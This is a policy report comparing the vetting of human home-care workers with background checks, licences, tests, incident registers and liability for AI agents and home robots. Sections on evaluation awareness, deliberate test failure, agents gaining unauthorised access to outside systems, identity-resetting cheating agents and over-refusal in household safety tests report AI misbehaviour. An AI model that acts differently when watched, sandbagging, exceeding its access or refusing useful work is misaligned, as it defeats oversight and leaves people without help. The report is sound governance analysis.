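Arizona's registry can't confirm the Kansas result, although The Lewin Group cites both states as evidence of a link. Of the 4,154 people in the registry in April 2006, 26% had an earlier conviction, but that share is high partly because a conviction can itself lead to an entry. Arizona's board of nursing opens an investigation, which creates an entry, when someone complains about an aide, and also when a background check finds a record or an applicant admits to one.

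Between 1996 and 2003, 5,706 people in Illinois whose convictions barred them from caregiving jobs asked for a waiver, and the state granted 4,130. It later revoked 97 waivers, 38 for abuse, neglect or theft and 59 for another disqualifying conviction. So fewer than 1% of the people with waivers lost them for harming or stealing from someone in their care, though the state may not have found out about every case. This shows that case-by-case review can pick out many people with serious records who go on to work without a known problem. It doesn't show that the whole list of disqualifying offences was pointless, because officials presumably approved the applicants who looked safest.

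An agency should still run the check. It costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and an agency that skips it may be liable for negligent hiring. But the check mostly screens out a small number of people with alarming histories and provides little information about everyone else.

### Whether the same agent comes back

An AI agent has no fingerprints to link it to a past record, and what a family calls "the assistant" combines several parts. These are a model, whose weights are the numbers it learned in training; a system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions to the model; a memory; and the tools it may use. A robot also has a body. A company can run copies of the same weights in many places at once, and can change the prompt, tools and login details while leaving the model the same (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*).

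Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested what happens when a company replaces an agent's model and keeps everything else. They gave three openly available models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a workplace decision with a correct answer and pushed back on its choice. They ran 5,760 of these tests across 12 regulated fields and four versions of the set-up.

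Every model promised to follow the rules in every run. With the same description and memories, GLM-5.3-Flash then broke them 6.2% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 5.5% and Gemma 4 2.9%. Swapping Gemma for either of the others changed the agent's behaviour by more than chance would explain, though only just for DeepSeek. Swapping GLM for DeepSeek made no clear difference. An employer who asked the agent whether it would follow the rules would have heard the same promise before and after any of these swaps.

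The same experiment shows how much a prompt can matter. When Kang and colleagues removed the description and memories, Gemma's rate of rule-breaking tripled to 8.8%, while the other two models hardly changed. They also told the agents that their infrastructure had been updated but their values had not, with no clear effect. The tests used multiple-choice office problems, and switching between rival companies' models is a bigger change than most updates. Still, if a seller rewrites the prompt of the woman's bill-paying assistant, nobody can know without testing whether its old record still applies.

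When the software moves to a new robot body, only part of its record still applies. Software that spoke patiently to the woman from a light robot will probably speak patiently from a heavier one, but its record of not knocking over cups is little evidence of how the new arms will move. Similarly, if an update lets the robot help her out of her chair, it has no record of lifting a person, even if it has carried many blankets.

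| What changes | What may stay the same | What the old record is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Model, body, name | A starting estimate, until someone retests the agent |
| Model | Name, memory, instructions, body | Faults in the body; little about judgement |
| Robot body | Model, memory, instructions | Conversation and account tasks; little about movement |
| Remote operator | Everything the family can see | Nothing about how the new operator behaves |

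A large advantage of copying is that each copy's record is evidence about all the others. Suppose one version of the robot has spent 3,000 months in homes, added up across all copies, without a serious accident. Dividing 3 by the number of months, a standard statistical shortcut called the rule of three, gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below one serious accident per 1,000 months. A thousand robots would build up that record in three months, while a human aide would need 250 years.

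This works only if the homes resemble the woman's, someone would have noticed any accidents, and the robots stayed the same throughout. If the maker changes the software every month, a thousand robots accumulate at most 1,000 months of use on each version. Even with no accidents, that record can only show a rate below three per 1,000 months. Makers often have good reasons to update, such as fixing a security hole. But families then have to choose between the newest version and one with a long record, and few makers tell them so.

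### Giving an agent a lasting identity

Keeping a record requires knowing which agent did what. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running copy of a system an identifier linked to information such as its test results and past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which links one plane to its incidents and maintenance. Someone could use the identifier to find incidents involving one copy, one version or every version of a system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends identifiers for individual copies, because without them nobody can tell which of several identical agents made a mistake.

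The basic unit in Chan and colleagues' proposal is roughly a single chat session, which is too short for a household because an assistant that opened a new session each morning would begin every day with a clean record. The tail number seems a better model. An aircraft keeps its number when it gets a new engine, and mechanics record the change in the maintenance log. The woman's assistant could likewise keep one number for as long as it serves her, with a log of each new model, prompt, body and operating company.

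A number alone doesn't prove much, because a fraudster could copy it. Chan and colleagues therefore want the issuer to sign each identifier digitally and bind it to the agent's messages, so that a bank can check that the number belongs to the agent using it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could carry certifications, and that those who deal with agents might start to demand them. A bank that enforces an agent's spending limits already has a reason to demand them.

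Little of this exists yet. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April 2026 and found none that covered an agent's whole life cycle, from registration through delegation to retirement. They also cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% used shared access keys for them. These businesses have IT departments, and a household is unlikely to do better by itself.

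An agent without a lasting identity can easily shed a bad reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can behave honestly and keep its reputation, or cheat once and start again in a worse position. The agent does better by cheating if the immediate gain plus the value of starting again, minus the cost of starting again, exceeds the value of staying honest. Cheating therefore becomes more attractive as new identities get cheaper. The result is theoretical, and its main application is to agents that trade on blockchains, where anyone can create a new identity.

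The same calculation applies to a company that sells household agents. Amazon would lose a great deal if it had to abandon the Alexa name, but a small startup whose assistant had paid the wrong people could relaunch it a month later under a new name. The record should therefore cover the company and its owners as well as the product.

### Incident registers and deployment history

The nearest thing to a criminal-records office for AI is a handful of public incident registers. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, while the OECD classes events that led to harm as incidents and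 events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. Neither kind of entry is equivalent to a registry finding against a nurse aide, which a state makes after investigating.

Both registers learn about incidents mainly from the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same problem in 1,331 incidents involving children. Sudden, alarming events involving lawsuits are recorded, but slow harms such as growing dependence rarely are. Every account came from someone other than the child. An assistant that quietly pays a bill twice each month for a woman with dementia is unlikely to make the news either.

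The registers also don't record how much each product is used. In the data behind *Whose Risks Count?*, OpenAI had more incidents than any listed American company except Alphabet. OpenAI also has an enormous number of users and gets constant press attention, so the count is almost no help in judging how risky its products are per hour of use. A family that chose the maker with the fewest entries might simply be choosing a little-known one.

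Agents create a further difficulty because a short news story rarely explains which step went wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is an attempt to fix this.

Each entry has fields for how the agent failed, which the general registers don't explicitly provide. A field is marked as missing when the public evidence doesn't fill it. The missing details are usually stored on the maker's computers.

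*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep those details, including any errors the agent met and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For the woman's assistant, this could show whether it chose the wrong pads or the shop swapped them. These logs are also private, so an investigator should see only the part relevant to the incident, not her whole year of purchases.

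According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act has required makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. However, amendments have delayed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly.

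*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death and serious harm to health or property. A broken hip would probably qualify, but a $300 payment to the wrong company probably wouldn't. Reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, so the daughter can't look up the assistant's record before she installs it.

A family considering an agent most needs its deployment history, a record of how long each version has worked in homes, what it did there and how often it went wrong. For a bill-paying assistant, that could be the number of payments made, the number sent to the wrong place and the date of the last major change. Makers can collect most of this automatically, but no public register holds it for household agents, so the family has to rely on what the maker chooses to tell them.

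### References from an interested party

Employers had to judge strangers by their past records long before computers. In eighteenth-century Britain, a servant looking for work needed a "character", a reference from a former master. Forged ones were common enough that Parliament passed an Act against them in 1792. It set a £20 fine for posing as a master to give a false reference, for lying in writing about how long or in what job a servant had worked, and for using a forged or altered reference. Parliament evidently thought that households deserved protection from lies about the past of strangers they let in.

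An AI developer's published report on its own model, including the results of evaluations before release, is like a reference for a household servant. The report is worth reading because the developer knows the model better than anyone. But the developer earns money each time a household agrees to use the model, whereas a former employer had little to gain from praising a servant who had already left.

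Developers sometimes report bad conduct. Pustozerova and colleagues cite accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 after their agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Publishing these accounts counts in the companies' favour, but the incidents affected other organisations, which might have discovered and revealed them anyway. When a robot frightens a woman in her bedroom, no outside organisation is there to discover it, so the robot's maker could more easily keep quiet.

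The 1792 Act could be a model for a modest rule today. A company that knowingly gives false figures about its agent's record should pay a penalty, even if nobody has yet been harmed. This rule wouldn't cover omissions, which were also a weakness of the old law. A master who left missing spoons out of a servant's reference had little to fear. A standard form would help, because a blank space beside "wrong payments in the past year" is easier to notice than an omitted fact. An outside auditor should also be able to compare the form with the company's logs.

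### Checking remote operators

Checking remote operators requires no new theory of identity. They are people with names, fingerprints and pasts, so a company can check them the way an agency checks an aide. An operator can watch the woman undress, read her bank letters and move a machine that is standing next to her, though they can't walk off with her ring.

Public statements about the checks operators must pass are hard to find from either 1X, the maker of NEO, or Weave, the maker of Isaac 1. A family can't learn from 1X's controls on remote sessions whether the person looking through the cameras has a conviction for fraud or voyeurism. The companies may well run thorough checks, as many employers do, but families can't rely on checks that nobody has described to them.

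It is unclear whether existing law requires a background check for someone who operates a home robot remotely. The national programme covered long-term care employees with direct access to patients, and its designers were thinking of workers in the building. But states can interpret contact broadly. The Lewin Group noted that Florida checked housekeeping, maintenance and kitchen staff in care facilities because they came into contact with residents. There is a stronger case for checking an operator who can touch someone with a robot's hand than for checking a cook.

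Private companies can't receive federal criminal records through Rap Back, according to Maryland's Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability. Maryland's child-care centres rely on their state licensing office, which receives the details and tells the centre to contact it. Robot makers would need a similar office and a state law authorising it to check their operators. Commercial record searches are available in the meantime, but they don't include FBI alerts. If an operator works abroad, an American search may find nothing because the records are in that country, so the company would also need a police certificate from there.

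The company also has to know who is operating each robot. A family would notice if a different aide came to the door, but they can't tell by looking at a robot that one operator has taken over from another. Each operator should have a personal login, and the company should record who was connected to which home and when. Before approving a session, the family should be able to see that the operator has passed a background check and when it was last updated. If the company receives an alert that an operator has been arrested, it can cut off that person's access to every robot within minutes, faster than a home care agency could collect door keys from an aide.

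## Licences, tests and inspections

A licence is meant to show competence, whereas a background check covers past harm. In home care, a licence may apply to the worker, the agency that employs her, or equipment such as a hoist. An aide who loses a personal licence can't simply move to another employer, but if an authority closes an agency, its aides can start work for a rival the next week. Approval of a hoist covers the motor and the straps, but not whether an aide fastens the straps properly.

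An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it is a product that does a worker's job. A regulator could approve a robot's battery and joints, as it would for a hoist, without finding out whether the robot will carry hot tea past a woman who is unsteady on her feet.

### Who needs a licence to work in a home

In the United States, agencies that provide medical care at home under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, may use only home health aides who have passed a competence test. New aides normally need at least 75 hours of training first, including 16 hours of supervised practice. Companionship and help with washing and cooking often count as non-medical home care, which no general federal training standard covers. Only some states license the agencies that provide this care.

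In England, a business that offers personal care, such as help with washing, must register with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and rates it. England has no register of individual care workers, whereas Scotland and Wales register both the provider and the worker.

| Place | Licence for the agency | Licence for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| US home health care under Medicare | Yes, with regular inspections | Training and a test, but often no personal licence |
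| US non-medical home care | In some states | Rarely |
| England | Yes, from the CQC | No |
| Scotland | Yes, from the Care Inspectorate | Yes, from the Scottish Social Services Council |
| Wales | Yes, from Care Inspectorate Wales | Yes, from Social Care Wales |

Registration doesn't guarantee a recent inspection. In her 2024 review of the Care Quality Commission for the British government, Penny Dash found that about one in five of the locations the regulator could inspect had never received a rating.

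An engineer who mends gas boilers must be on a register, but many other people who enter homes need no licence, including gardeners, babysitters, cleaners who have a key to the house and, in most places, aides whom the family hires directly. The boundaries can look odd. In England, a childminder who looks after small children in her own home must register, but a nanny who does the same work in the child's home need not.

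A family that admits an unlicensed AI agent isn't doing anything unusual. But families can usually judge a cleaner's work by looking at the floor, and they would find it much harder to judge how a robot will react when an old woman grabs its arm. A licence ought to settle that sort of question before the robot arrives.

### Whether licences protect customers

The best data on licences for people who work in homes come from repairs and decorating. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large American website where customers ask painters, builders and similar workers for quotes. Their 2020 working paper describes more than a million requests over at least eight months.

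Workers could upload proof of a licence to the website, but customers saw a badge only after the website had verified it, typically about six days later. Because a worker was equally qualified before and after the badge appeared, Farronato and colleagues could isolate the effect of showing customers a licence. They found no statistically significant change in the worker's chance of being hired, whereas a first review clearly increased it.

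In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% put licensing among their three main reasons for choosing the person they hired. Only 61% were sure that this person had a licence, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract. Some customers may assume that everyone who does this work has one.

Licensing laws could improve the work even if customers ignore the badge, so the researchers also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. Stricter rules were associated with fewer bids and higher prices, but not with better reviews or a higher chance that customers would use the website again.

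This is decent evidence against requiring house painters to complete a long course of study, but weak evidence about home care, because satisfaction with a repair is a poor measure of protection from abuse. A customer can see whether a tap still drips, but the woman with dementia may not remember that her aide was rough, or may be afraid to mention it. Her daughter, who writes the review, sees a clean kitchen and an aide who arrives on time. Farronato and colleagues warn that ratings can miss dangers a customer doesn't notice, and that even their large sample might not reveal rare but serious mistakes.

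App store ratings of an AI assistant would have the same weakness. The daughter is likely to be the one rating it, and she may give it five stars for saving her an hour a week even though it pays for a subscription her mother never wanted.

If a licence makes each care visit more expensive, some families will buy fewer visits, and people who miss help with washing as a result will be no safer. Any licence for AI agents should therefore concentrate on the tasks that could do serious harm.

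### How nursing homes behave when inspectors come

Licences for care providers depend on inspections, and providers can prepare for them. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) uses daily payroll records from nearly all American nursing homes to measure what changes when inspectors arrive. At the peak, the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of nurse assistants' work in a day. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients and sent 4% more away temporarily, mostly to hospital, which left fewer residents for each member of staff.

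The day after the inspection, staffing fell back to its usual level or slightly below. Inspections are officially unannounced, but Chen and Dillender mention anecdotes of homes learning the date in advance. Even without advance notice, a manager can call in extra staff once an inspection starts, because it lasts several days.

An inspector therefore sees a better home than the residents usually live in. The ratings might still rank the homes roughly correctly, and Chen and Dillender tested this using deaths. Sicker people may choose different homes, so instead of comparing death rates directly, they used how close patients happened to live to a well-rated home. Patients who lived closer were more likely to go to one, but their age and medical history didn't predict a lower risk of death. Across 5.6 million cases, a stay in a home with an above-median rating lowered the chance of dying within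 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5% of the average risk.

That is a real difference for a rating based on a few unrepresentative days. It was larger among homes that raised their staffing less during inspections, as one would expect if temporary staffing increases hide information. But the ratings explained only about 10% of the variation in how homes affected mortality, so they are a modest clue for a family choosing between two particular homes.

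Inspections can also change behaviour through penalties. Chen and Dillender followed 14 kinds of citation and found that some led to lasting improvements, while those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. For home robots, a rule limiting how hard an arm may press on a person would probably work better than a rule that the robot must behave appropriately.

### Safety standards for home robots

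A technical standard sets out how to make a kind of product safe. Unlike a licence, it is often voluntary, though laws, insurers and retailers may give makers strong reasons to follow it. In the United States, a household robot generally needs no federal approval before it goes on sale, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if the robot proves dangerous.

The main international standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry one. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The revision also covers commercial service robots but excludes medical ones. That exclusion matters for the woman's family because a robot that its maker sells to help disabled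 people stand may count as a medical device. American regulators already treat powered patient lifts as medical devices.

Most of the standard concerns physical hazards, though it briefly covers the robot's judgement too. The contents page of the 2024 draft lists batteries, sharp shapes, noise, overheating, falls and collisions. The draft has about eight pages on the robot's motion and about one on "autonomous decisions and actions". A consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body, also includes wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards.

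A maker could follow that page and still have little idea what counts as good enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute. Lee argues that the proposed update deals with identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits or test methods for the complicated ways people and robots work together. It also has no means of enforcement.

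UL 3300, a standard for the United States and Canada, covers service, communication, education and entertainment robots. It deals mainly with electric shock, fire, moving parts and the reliability of the controls that keep a robot from hurting someone. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is a January draft of a standard specifically for household robots.

Researchers have concentrated on the same dangers as the standards. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and that standards lagged behind the technology. This emphasis is understandable, since engineers can measure the force of a collision, but nobody has an equally good way to measure whether a robot should have brought a woman her tablets after she said she had already taken them.

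### What European law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it. If a machine can act with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The maker must also make it possible to correct the machine at any time. An outside body must assess certain machines that use machine learning for a safety function and whose behaviour keeps evolving. Lawyers may argue over whether that includes a robot whose model changes only when the maker sends an update.

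The Regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, but a humanoid that folds towels and may later lift a person is harder to classify. Its maker would have to decide how to classify it before knowing which rules applied.

The AI Act comes closer to regulating judgement. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The July 2026 amendments delayed these requirements and arranged for most of those covering machinery to apply through the Machinery Regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that, under the original Act, a maker might have had to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission is to write the relevant health and safety requirements.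 SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says they must apply from 2 August 2028.

A robot sold in 2027 may therefore meet every rule then in force without having to satisfy the detailed AI requirements. Even after 2028, much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The amendments narrowed that definition, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Software that stops an arm before it hits someone clearly counts, but software that plans the morning's chores may not, even though it determines whether the robot carries boiling water while the woman is on her way to the bathroom.

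| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What they require of the robot's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision in its final stages by June | Makers should reduce harm from wrong decisions, but the standard sets no pass mark |
| UL 3300 | In use in the US and Canada | Little beyond reliable safety controls |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The robot must keep to its defined task and space |
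| EU AI Act | Requirements for machinery due by 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation | Probably oversight and risk management, once the Commission has written the details |

### No licence for an agent that pays bills

No licence appears to exist anywhere specifically for assistants like the woman's, which pays her bills. The robot standards don't apply because it has no body. The AI Act doesn't list paying household bills as a high-risk use, though it forbids AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

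Financial law covers some of the companies involved. In Britain and the EU, a business that starts payments from customers' bank accounts through the banks' own connections generally needs authorisation. In the United States, many companies that hold or transmit customers' money need state licences. These rules cover things such as security and who holds the money, but not whether the assistant can recognise a forged gas bill. An assistant that works through an ordinary web browser may fall outside them.

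People who do this work often have no licence either. A "daily money manager", who visits older clients to sort their post and pay their bills, needs none in most American states. Families rely on references and bank statements instead. It would be hard to justify requiring a full licence for software that pays five fixed bills within limits the bank enforces, when an unlicensed person may pay the same bills. The case for a licence is much stronger if the software can choose whom to pay.

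### Testing whether a robot can do the chores

Companies already test their own robots. In September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its humanoid to work there without any new training. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, which relays the company's own account, the robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels.

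Figure had trained the robot on these three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It got no credit for finishing part of a job, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety even once.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version given the same training on the chores, but no earlier training on a vast collection of recordings of human activity, succeeded in 9%. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) gives 8%, but the improvement was large either way.

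If the robot had a 56% chance of completing each chore and the outcomes were independent, it would complete three in a row about 18% of the time. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre in Shenzhen, says in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* that the result still awaits independent verification and that the robot is far less reliable than a commercial product needs to be.

The headline figure also mixes harmless failures with dangerous ones. A half-folded towel and a robot that someone had to stop before it hit a lamp both count as failures. The second matters far more to the woman's family, and a safety regulator would want dangerous failures counted separately. The regulator would also want trials with people in the way, including people who are confused, slow or asleep in a chair.

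Tests of skill go out of date quickly. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. If a law fixed one list of chores as its test, every robot would soon be able to pass.

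### Testing household judgement

A robot can be good at making beds and still have poor judgement. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests whether an AI system notices dangers as it does household tasks. It has 161 simulated scenes containing 388 safety risks. Some risks are visible at the start, while others result from the system's own actions. For example, if it turns on a stove to cook, it should turn the stove off afterwards.

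*IS-Bench* checks whether a system removes a danger before it takes the risky step. An older kind of test might look only at the final state of the kitchen, so it would pass a robot that heated oil beside a paper towel and then moved the towel. In 2025 tests, leading models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families often failed to remove the danger in time. Telling the models to think about safety helped, but often made them worse at finishing the task.

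Those models are old now, and newer ones may do much better. The conflict between safety and finishing the job will probably remain after the scores are out of date, because a robot can avoid nearly every accident by refusing to do anything. A useful test therefore has to report both safety and task completion. A robot that won't bring the woman water because she might spill it would prevent a spill but could leave her dehydrated.

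A simulated kitchen leaves out risks in the woman's home that its designers didn't think of, such as the stool she moves every night to check the window. Regulators would therefore also need tests in real homes, starting with actors or healthy volunteers rather than frail residents.

### When an agent knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. The evidence for it comes mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models' abilities and conduct. In the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often recognised when its conduct was being tested, and generally behaved unusually well when it did.

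Anthropic's researchers then suppressed patterns of activity inside the model linked to recognising a test, and ran some of the tests again. Bad behaviour increased in some cases, though it generally stayed no more common than in earlier models. This suggests that some, but not most, of the model's good behaviour depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was getting in the way of outside testing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a short examination by Apollo Research, a safety lab. Apollo saw no clear signs of extreme misconduct in its early tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think the results revealed much either way. Apollo gave no formal assessment because designing better experiments would have taken too long.

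Like a nursing home on inspection day, an AI agent may behave better during a test than afterwards, but the causes differ. A nursing home drops its extra staff because they cost money. An agent may behave just as well on ordinary days, since good conduct takes no extra resources, or it may behave worse for reasons nobody understands. Nobody can tell which from test results alone. An agent can also mistake a real home for a simulation, which could make it careless with a real kettle.

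A test can still show what an agent is unable to do. If a robot drops a cup in a test, when it is presumably doing its best, it will drop cups in a private home too. Failures are therefore more informative than passes, except where an agent might fail on purpose, for example to hide an ability that its developer would restrict. Gripping and balancing are also harder to fake than honesty or patience, so an agent's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of conduct more than tests of physical skill.

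Test results might also rank agents correctly even if they make every agent look better than it is, as inspection ratings do for nursing homes. But Chen and Dillender could show this only because they had death records for millions of patients. Nobody has comparable records of what happens after AI agents enter homes. Until someone collects them, a family has no good reason to assume that the agent with the best test score will be the safest in use. An agent could even rank higher because it is better at spotting tests.

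Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work. With the family's consent, they could test the bill-paying assistant on real bills and include a forged one without warning, much as shops use mystery shoppers. If the assistant pays the forged bill into an account the testers control, they can return the money. It would be wrong to test a robot by sending a frightened old woman into its path, so regulators will have to rely more on supervised trials and records from actual use when they assess physical care.

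### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Inspectors who are always on site are harder to fool than those who visit once a year. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations publish independently within agreed areas of work, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

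Evaluators with this access could see how a model behaved in training and everyday use, as well as in tests designed for outsiders. By comparing these records, they might notice if an agent behaved well with testers but was careless with customers.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the present arrangements look a little stronger than they are. An examiner has legal powers, and a bank can't send her away because it dislikes her findings. METR and the others have access because the companies agreed to it. These evaluators also concentrate on the risks of the most advanced models, not on whether a particular robot can safely help someone out of a chair. They might have evaluated the model inside a household product, but they would not have evaluated the robot's body, instructions or remote operators.

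A home-robot company could still copy the arrangement on a smaller scale by giving one or two outside evaluators access to its failure reports, recordings from homes that have agreed to share them, and every session in which a remote operator had to intervene. Those interventions are worth counting because a family that sees only the finished chore may think the robot did it alone.

### A licence for one version and a list of tasks

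It would be better to license a particular version of the software, in a particular robot body, for a list of tasks than to license "a home robot" in general, since the same machine might fetch a blanket this year and lift a person next year. Aviation authorities do something similar when they certify an aircraft design and require approval for major changes to it. Drivers are also used to licences that cover cars but not lorries.

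For the woman's family, such a scheme might look like this:

| Task | Licence needed? | Test before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a blanket | No, ordinary product rules would do | The maker's own trials |
| Carry a hot drink | Yes | Runs in unfamiliar homes, with people stepping into the robot's path |
| Open the front door | Yes | Callers who lie about who they are |
| Help her out of a chair | Yes, and probably approval as a medical device | Weighted dummies, then healthy volunteers, then patients with a trained aide present |
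| Pay five listed bills within the bank's limits | No | The maker's own trials |
| Choose whom to pay | Yes | Unannounced tests with forged, duplicate and inflated bills |

The tasks that need no licence are roughly those a family could hire a cleaner or ask a neighbour to do. Exempting them keeps costs down, which matters because Farronato and colleagues found higher prices under stricter rules. It also lets small companies start with a simple product and seek approval for riskier tasks later.

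A new model can change how an agent behaves under the same name, so the maker should repeat the tests before sending an update to homes. Urgent security fixes could be an exception, because delaying them would leave every robot open to attack during testing. The maker could install these fixes at once and repeat the tests within, say, two weeks. An update that adds a task would always need fresh approval.

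The authority should also keep some of its tests secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise developers could train their agents on the questions, perhaps without meaning to, and a high score would show only that an agent had seen them before. Evaluators could run the secret tests at the company, at times the authority chooses.

A regulator may take months to remove a human aide from a register, but it could withdraw a robot's licence for one task and order the maker to switch that task off in every home the same afternoon. That speed would be very useful if robots had begun to drop people. It could also leave someone who needs help getting out of a chair with nobody to lift her, so before a maker gets a licence for lifting, it should have to show that it can send a human aide within a few hours.

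## Liability: who answers for harm

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If a robot breaks a woman's hip while lifting her, taking away its licence to lift people won't cover her operation or the months of extra care she needs. Liability determines who has to pay for them. It may also make companies more careful beforehand, because they know they could have to pay.

### Vicarious liability, negligent hiring and bonds

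If an aide injures the woman, her family can sue the aide, but few aides could pay for a broken hip. The family's lawyer will therefore seek damages from the agency.

Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for a worker's wrong, even when the employer was not at fault. An agency that trained an aide well and visited the family every month still has to pay for the aide's wrong.

Negligent hiring or supervision is the agency's own failure. Under the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *Keith v. Health-Pro Home Care Servs., Inc* (2022), a claimant must prove that there was a specific negligent act, that the worker was unfit for the job, that the employer knew this or could have found out with ordinary care, and that the unfitness led to the injury. A background check helps an agency defend itself against such a claim because it shows care in hiring, but it is no defence to vicarious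 liability.

Liability insurance pays claims against the agency up to a limit, though many policies exclude deliberate abuse unless the agency buys extra cover. A fidelity bond covers theft, and is what a cleaning company usually means when it calls its staff "bonded". Many of these bonds pay only after the worker is convicted, and the issuer may then reclaim the money from the agency.

### When a trusted worker abuses someone

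Judges used to find it hard to hold an employer vicariously liable for sexual abuse, since abuse is the opposite of what the employer hired the worker to do. A Canadian case changed this. The Children's Foundation, a non-profit, ran two homes in British Columbia for emotionally troubled children. Its staff did everything a parent would, including bathing the children and tucking them in. The Foundation made enquiries about one new employee and heard that he was suitable. He was a paedophile, and a court later convicted him of 19 counts of sexual abuse.

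In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), Justice Beverley McLachlin held the Foundation liable without finding that it had been careless. She asked whether the employer's enterprise, and the power it gave the worker, had materially increased the risk of abuse. The answer depends on how much opportunity and power the job gave the worker, how much intimacy it involved, and how vulnerable the victims were. An employer isn't liable just because a wrong happened at work, so it wouldn't have to pay for the damage if a security guard started a fire for his own amusement.

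McLachlin gave two main reasons for this rule. It compensates the victim through someone who can afford to pay, and it gives the employer an incentive to take more precautions than negligence law requires. An aide who bathes a woman with dementia behind a closed door has the kind of power McLachlin described.

English judges soon reached a similar result. The warden of a school boarding house had abused boys in his care, and he and his wife were usually the only staff there. The trial judge rejected a claim that the employer had been negligent in selecting or controlling the warden, according to the House of Lords' *Lister and Others v Hesley Hall Ltd* (2001). The Lords still held the employer vicariously liable, because the abuse was so closely connected with the warden's job that liability was fair and just, as Legal Action Group's *Lister v Hesley Hall Ltd* explains.

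The UK Supreme Court's *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017) extended vicarious liability to cover abuse by foster parents, who weren't council employees. The council took the claimant into care when she was seven, and foster parents in two homes abused her. The council had not been negligent in choosing or supervising them, but the judges held it liable by four votes to one. Lord Reed reasoned that the council had recruited and trained the foster parents to do its own work, and had placed children where it couldn't watch closely, knowing that this carried some risk of abuse. He thought that if society runs that risk for the good of most children, the few who suffer shouldn't bear the harm alone.

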